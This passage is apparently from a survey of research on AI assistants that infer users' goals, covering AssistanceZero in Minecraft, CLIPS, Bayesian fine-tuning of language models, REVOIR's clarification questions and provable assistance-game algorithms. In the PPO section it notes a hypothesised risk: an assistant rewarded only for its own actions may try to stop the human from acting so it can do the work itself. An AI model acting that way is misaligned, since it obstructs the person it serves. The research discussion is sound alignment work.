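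In simulations with few questions, this prior improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method that also chose its questions using a posterior. In a study with real users, the prior and the explanations each helped the robot infer what people wanted. But the robot starts with a short list of features, such as distances and angles, and its reward function is a weighted sum of them. Nobody has a comparable list for everything that makes a language model's answer good.

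## Assistants that infer the user's goal: Minecraft and conversation

Most of the Bayesian assistants described so far chose among a few goals or weighed a short list of features, so they don't show whether explicit goal inference works on a larger problem. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Their assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier ones.

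### The house-building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. A human and an assistant move around the grid, placing and breaking blocks. Each has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Only the human can see the house they are supposed to build. Every correct placement or removal gives both players a reward of 1, and every wrong one gives both −1.

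If the assistant thinks a block belongs in an empty cell with probability p, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Placing it is worthwhile only if p is above 50%, and even then waiting may be better if the human is about to reveal more. The assistant needs to know little about the goal to dig out a foundation after the human has marked its outline, but much more to add decorations.

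Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, a program that plays the human's part, and then looked for the assistant that works best with it. This is simpler than solving the full assistance game, because the simulated human doesn't learn new ways to teach the assistant.

The first attempt used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and it barely helped. An untrained assistant doesn't know what the house looks like, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and it learns to place almost none. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, so the assistant has trouble telling which of its own actions were useful.

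PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing the right blocks. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant may then have a reason to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### Predicting the goal and planning with the prediction

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which plans by tree search, simulating different sequences of moves and exploring the promising ones further. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules of the game and a way to score the result. An assistant isn't given the human's next action or the blocks that will earn a reward, so it has to predict both.

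AssistanceZero's neural network takes the history of play and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next
- the actions that look most promising for the assistant
- the total reward the assistant can expect from here.

The tree search uses the first two outputs to simulate what would happen, and the other two to decide which possibilities to explore. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the true houses, the human's actual actions, the rewards and the actions the search preferred.

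The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 games, using houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero resembles Bayesian value learning in that it has a distribution over goals, updates it from human behaviour and plans for expected reward, but it never applies Bayes' theorem. Its network learns to predict houses by minimising the negative log of the probability it gave to the true house. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the exact posterior for the training houses and the chosen human model. The prediction is therefore a learned approximation to that posterior, and it is not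 guaranteed to be accurate for unfamiliar houses or people.

The network also predicts each cell separately. These predictions are enough to calculate the expected reward from placing one block, but they can't represent the belief that two walls will be made of the same material when that material is unknown.

When the researchers switched off the tree search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, completing 80.2% of the house with 158 human actions. The trained assistant can therefore run as an ordinary policy. Goal prediction and planning helped because they provided a much better training signal than reward alone.

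### A human model from 18 recorded games

To build a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, half of them with an experienced player acting as the assistant. They compared eight models, including these:

| Human model | Error in predicting real players' actions (cross-entropy) | Share of the house completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
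| Near-optimal play by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded games | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The model that approximates noisy rationality, the usual assumption in Bayesian value learning, was the worst at predicting people. The pure imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The combined model uses tree search to find rewarding actions while staying close to what the imitation model would do. It produced the assistants that worked best with the other human models, so the researchers used it for the rest of the experiments.

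This result should encourage anyone who thinks a usable human model is too hard to obtain. But the researchers could learn the model from so few games only because they had told the players what to build and shown them the house as a transparent blueprint. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. The Minecraft researchers avoided this problem because they already knew the players' goals, but nobody can specify a person's values in advance the way they specified the house.

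### Comparison with imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants in the way that developers train coding assistants and chatbots. They pretrained a network on 10,000 simulated games with the goal hidden, so that it learned to predict what a human would do next. As an assistant, this network acts when it is confident of the human's next action. They then fine-tuned it on the recorded play of the experienced assistant. In tests with the combined human model, the results were:

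| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant had few examples to copy, because only half of the 18 recorded games included an expert assistant. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, but more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which would require people to judge single actions. It is hard to say whether an assistant should have moved left or up. The experiment therefore supports goal inference over imitation when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't show that goal inference would beat a well-trained reward model.

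After a practice round, real players then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed them. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

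To get these results, the researchers needed a distribution of goals (a dataset of houses), a human model, a simulator in which the assistant could practise, and a reward that a program could calculate exactly from the true goal.

They suggest supplying the same components for a language model by using messages as the actions, written task descriptions as the goals, one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. They have not built this system, but other researchers have tested several of its parts.

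### Inferring goals from instructions and actions

When someone asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, the listener has to work out which one they need. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, a Bayesian assistant built to do this.

CLIPS starts with a uniform prior over a list of possible goals. It models the person as someone who plans what both they and the assistant should do, follows the plan with noisy rationality and sometimes mentions a few of its steps. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say those words if they meant a particular set of steps. CLIPS uses Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from the person's words and actions, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost to the person.

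CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. If it has been standing still and treats this as part of the person's plan, it may infer that they don't need help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by having CLIPS update only on the person's actions and words. Christiano made a similar point to Armstrong about answers that an agent has forced.

CLIPS was tested on 30 problems in a grid world where a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. A hundred human raters also judged what that person wanted and how the assistant should help.

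| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen actions that were the right help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% |
| Human judges | 67% | 83% |
| Bayesian inference from words only | 55% | 90% |
| Bayesian inference from actions only | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% |

On 25 problems in a simulated household, CLIPS, which combines words and actions, gave the true goal a probability of 63%, compared with 37% from words alone and 25% from actions alone. The benefit of combining the two is well supported. The comparison with GPT-4V, an early language model that accepts images, is weaker evidence. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each scene, had no worked examples and may have failed at the spatial reasoning. Language models have improved greatly since.

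CLIPS also shows why acting under uncertainty matters. In one problem, the person asks CLIPS to open a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to one gem the person might want and the other leads to two such gems, so CLIPS opens the door that leads to two. But CLIPS has to check every goal on its list, which would be impossible with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, and it can't ask which door the person meant.

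### Training language models to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this kind of inference themselves. In the main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user prefers. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are only 624 possible users, each with different preferences about these features, so the exact posterior can be computed after every choice.

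After five rounds, an exact Bayesian assistant chose the right flight 81% of the time on new sets of options. The best of eight language models did so 58% of the time, and most improved little after the first round. Asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways. One version of each model learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other learned from the exact Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds.

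| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian assistant's guesses were better training data than the correct answers because each was the best guess the evidence allowed. A correct recommendation in the first round depends on information the assistant doesn't have yet, so a model can't learn from it how to use the evidence that is available.

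The skill also transferred to other tasks without further training. Bayesian training raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on choosing real products in a simulated web shop. The web shop is the more important test because nobody had written a Bayesian model for it.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of the trained Gemma models. The estimate was closer to the true posterior after Bayesian training than after training on correct answers. Transplanting these internal beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the one trained on correct answers made the latter's recommendations more Bayesian, though still less so than those of the Bayesian-trained model. Bayesian training had therefore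 taught the model something about the user's preferences and how to use it, as well as which flights to recommend.

The finding that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help is out of date. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. Recent reasoning models matched exact posteriors on a test about classifying invented proteins, and when they could run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. But the test fixes the prior and the probability of each measurement in advance. So current models can do the updating, but someone still has to specify how a person's choices depend on their values.

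### Copying questions or copying beliefs

In the flight task the assistant only observes. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to ask questions as well. Its teacher was a small Bayesian program that always asked the question expected to be most informative. One version of the model learned only the teacher's questions and final answers. The other also learned to write down the teacher's beliefs before each question or answer. This directly compares learning a policy alone with also learning the beliefs behind it.

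| Task | Before training | Trained on actions only | Trained on beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out three hidden circuits: solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Recommending a film: best one chosen | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Guessing a word: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing beliefs made almost no difference for the circuits, where each answer reveals part of the solution and the model only has to collect the parts. It made a large difference for films, where the model has to infer how much the user values eight features and then compare 40 films. The model trained only on actions had learned to ask fairly good questions, but not to draw the right conclusion from the answers. When the researchers applied exact-style Bayesian inference to those answers, they recovered much of the teacher's success.

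This supports representing values explicitly when the final decision takes a lot of inference. But the skill didn't transfer when Li and colleagues trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. Hotels and flights both involve inferring from observed choices how much someone values each feature, whereas these three tasks have little in common. The teacher also needs a full list of hypotheses and a likelihood for each task, so designers still have to write a Bayesian model for every new kind of problem they want to teach.

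### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that wants to help shouldn't choose questions only by how much it would learn. An answer can remove a great deal of uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do, and every question takes up the user's time. The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve the assistant's help, minus the burden of asking.

Christiano's delivery robot assigns a 60% probability to the item going to the customer's home, so delivering it there without asking has an expected reward of 0.6. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Now suppose the customer can redirect the robot after a wrong delivery, and redirecting it reduces the reward by 0.2. Delivering to the home first is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the robot shouldn't ask.

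*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to conversation in a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, revises its beliefs after each answer and estimates how good the resulting action would be. The assistant asks a question only if the best one has a higher estimated value than acting immediately.

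The first test of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions. Methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR relied more on corrections and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods needed more. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't reliably help. At every effort setting above "low", they asked very few questions.

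In the second test, the assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With examples of users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of the users in those examples and 56.0% of the preferences of new users. A language model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

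REVOIR needs no training because a language model supplies the prior, the human model and the reward estimate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that the probabilities a language model gives to a user's words depend on irrelevant features such as typos and length, so they ask it to score how well each interpretation fits. The likelihood therefore comes from the language model's scores, with no stated theory of how people speak or err. Language models also simulated the users, although REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator.

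A language model may also fail to act on useful uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person described puzzle pieces and an AI model had to pick the right ones. When asked to give a probability for each piece, the three models tested became less certain as the descriptions became vaguer. But GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns, and GPT-5, which asked most often, did so on 16.7%.

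Asking questions based on these probabilities would help only partly, because the probabilities only weakly predicted actual mistakes. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty. In a study of 210 people, those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices. Precise descriptions, together with warnings that the researchers attached to wrong choices, cut this to 36%. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good. An assistant that uses poor beliefs to calculate whether a question is worth asking would have the same weakness.

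### Algorithms with guarantees

AssistanceZero and REVOIR come with no proof that they will find a good way to assist. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with such a proof. In each round, the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. The human acts, the assistant responds, and both then see the reward.

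Even a small game of this kind, with 10 preferences and 5 actions per player, has 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) pairs of policies. The algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this 63% grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Halving the average shortfall per round can therefore take 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that matches sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the bound improves to about √T, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average shortfall.

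These algorithms are not Bayesian, and the assistant needs no prior, posterior or model of the human. The human repeatedly computes a good plan for both players and changes it only rarely, while the assistant uses a general-purpose learning algorithm that can keep up with the changes. But the assistant must see the true reward after every round, and the human must follow the prescribed algorithm. Preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover a recommender that changes what its users want.

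*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* keeps Bayesian inference and finds a class of games where the robot can learn the goal from a single action. In its example, a human and a robot use four blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. With two blocks in place, a person working alone must put the third at the side to build shape A, but could put it at the side or on top to build shape B.

Suppose the person wants A, the robot gives A a probability of 25%, and the person places the block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it calculates the new probability of A as 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, so it still builds B. Placing the block on top would make the robot certain that the person wants B. The person therefore can't get A built, however rational the robot thinks they are.

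In the paper's method, the robot imagines a person who anticipates this naive robot. If that person wanted B, they would place the block on top, because the naive robot couldn't misread that. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal strategy in games where each goal can have its own distinct action, without the long-range planning that assistance games usually require.

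The saving in computation comes from making stronger assumptions about the human. Someone who wants B but isn't thinking about the robot may still place the block at the side, and the robot will then build A, whereas the naive robot would have built B. The paper responds that its robot at least gives people a way to communicate either goal.

### What direct methods save

The experiments differ in what the designers had to state and what the assistants took from data:

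| Assistant | Possible goals | Human model | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Dataset of houses | Learned from 18 games, with planning added | Tree search, or the policy trained with it |
| CLIPS | Written list | Noisy rationality, with a language model for the wording | Lowest expected cost |
| REVOIR | Proposed by a language model | Language model playing the user | Estimated value of asking and of acting |
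| Language model trained on a Bayesian's guesses | Written list, needed only for training | Exact likelihood, needed only for training | Directly |
| Fine-tuned Minecraft assistant | Implicit in recorded and simulated games | None stated | Directly, by imitation |

An assistant that acts directly doesn't need a list of goals, a reward function or a planning algorithm when it runs. If it learns purely by imitation, its designers may not need a simulator for training either. This removes much of the design work, especially for conversation, where nobody can list everything a user might want.

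But an assistant that acts directly still has a prior, which comes from its training data. Qiu and colleagues found evidence of this when they replaced the simulated users with 500 real people. The original language models, which had done little better than chance with simulated users, recommended flights well after a single round, but they still didn't improve when given more of a person's choices. The researchers attribute the good start to the models' prior, which favors things like cheaper flights and usually matches what people want. A person with unusual tastes would get worse recommendations, and the assistant wouldn't correct them because it doesn't learn from the person's choices.

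The same test shows that an unstated human model can be better than a stated one. People's choices often contradicted the preferences they had reported, so the exact Bayesian assistant and the fine-tuned models were less accurate with real people than with simulated users. The exact Bayesian assistant's likelihood assumes that choices match preferences, and it did worse than the language models trained to imitate it. Those models had acquired some tolerance for inconsistency that was not built into the Bayesian assistant.

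A designer could add noise to the exact assistant's likelihood and test that assumption by itself, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they compared eight human models. To alter the same assumption in a language model, the designer has to change its training data or prompt and then check what else is different. Explicit models therefore take more work to build but are easier to correct, provided that the designer has some independent evidence of what people want. For the Minecraft players, that evidence was a blueprint, and for the simulated travellers, it was the preferences that the researchers chose. The real travellers had only their stated preferences and their choices, and when these disagreed, nothing in the data showed which to believe.
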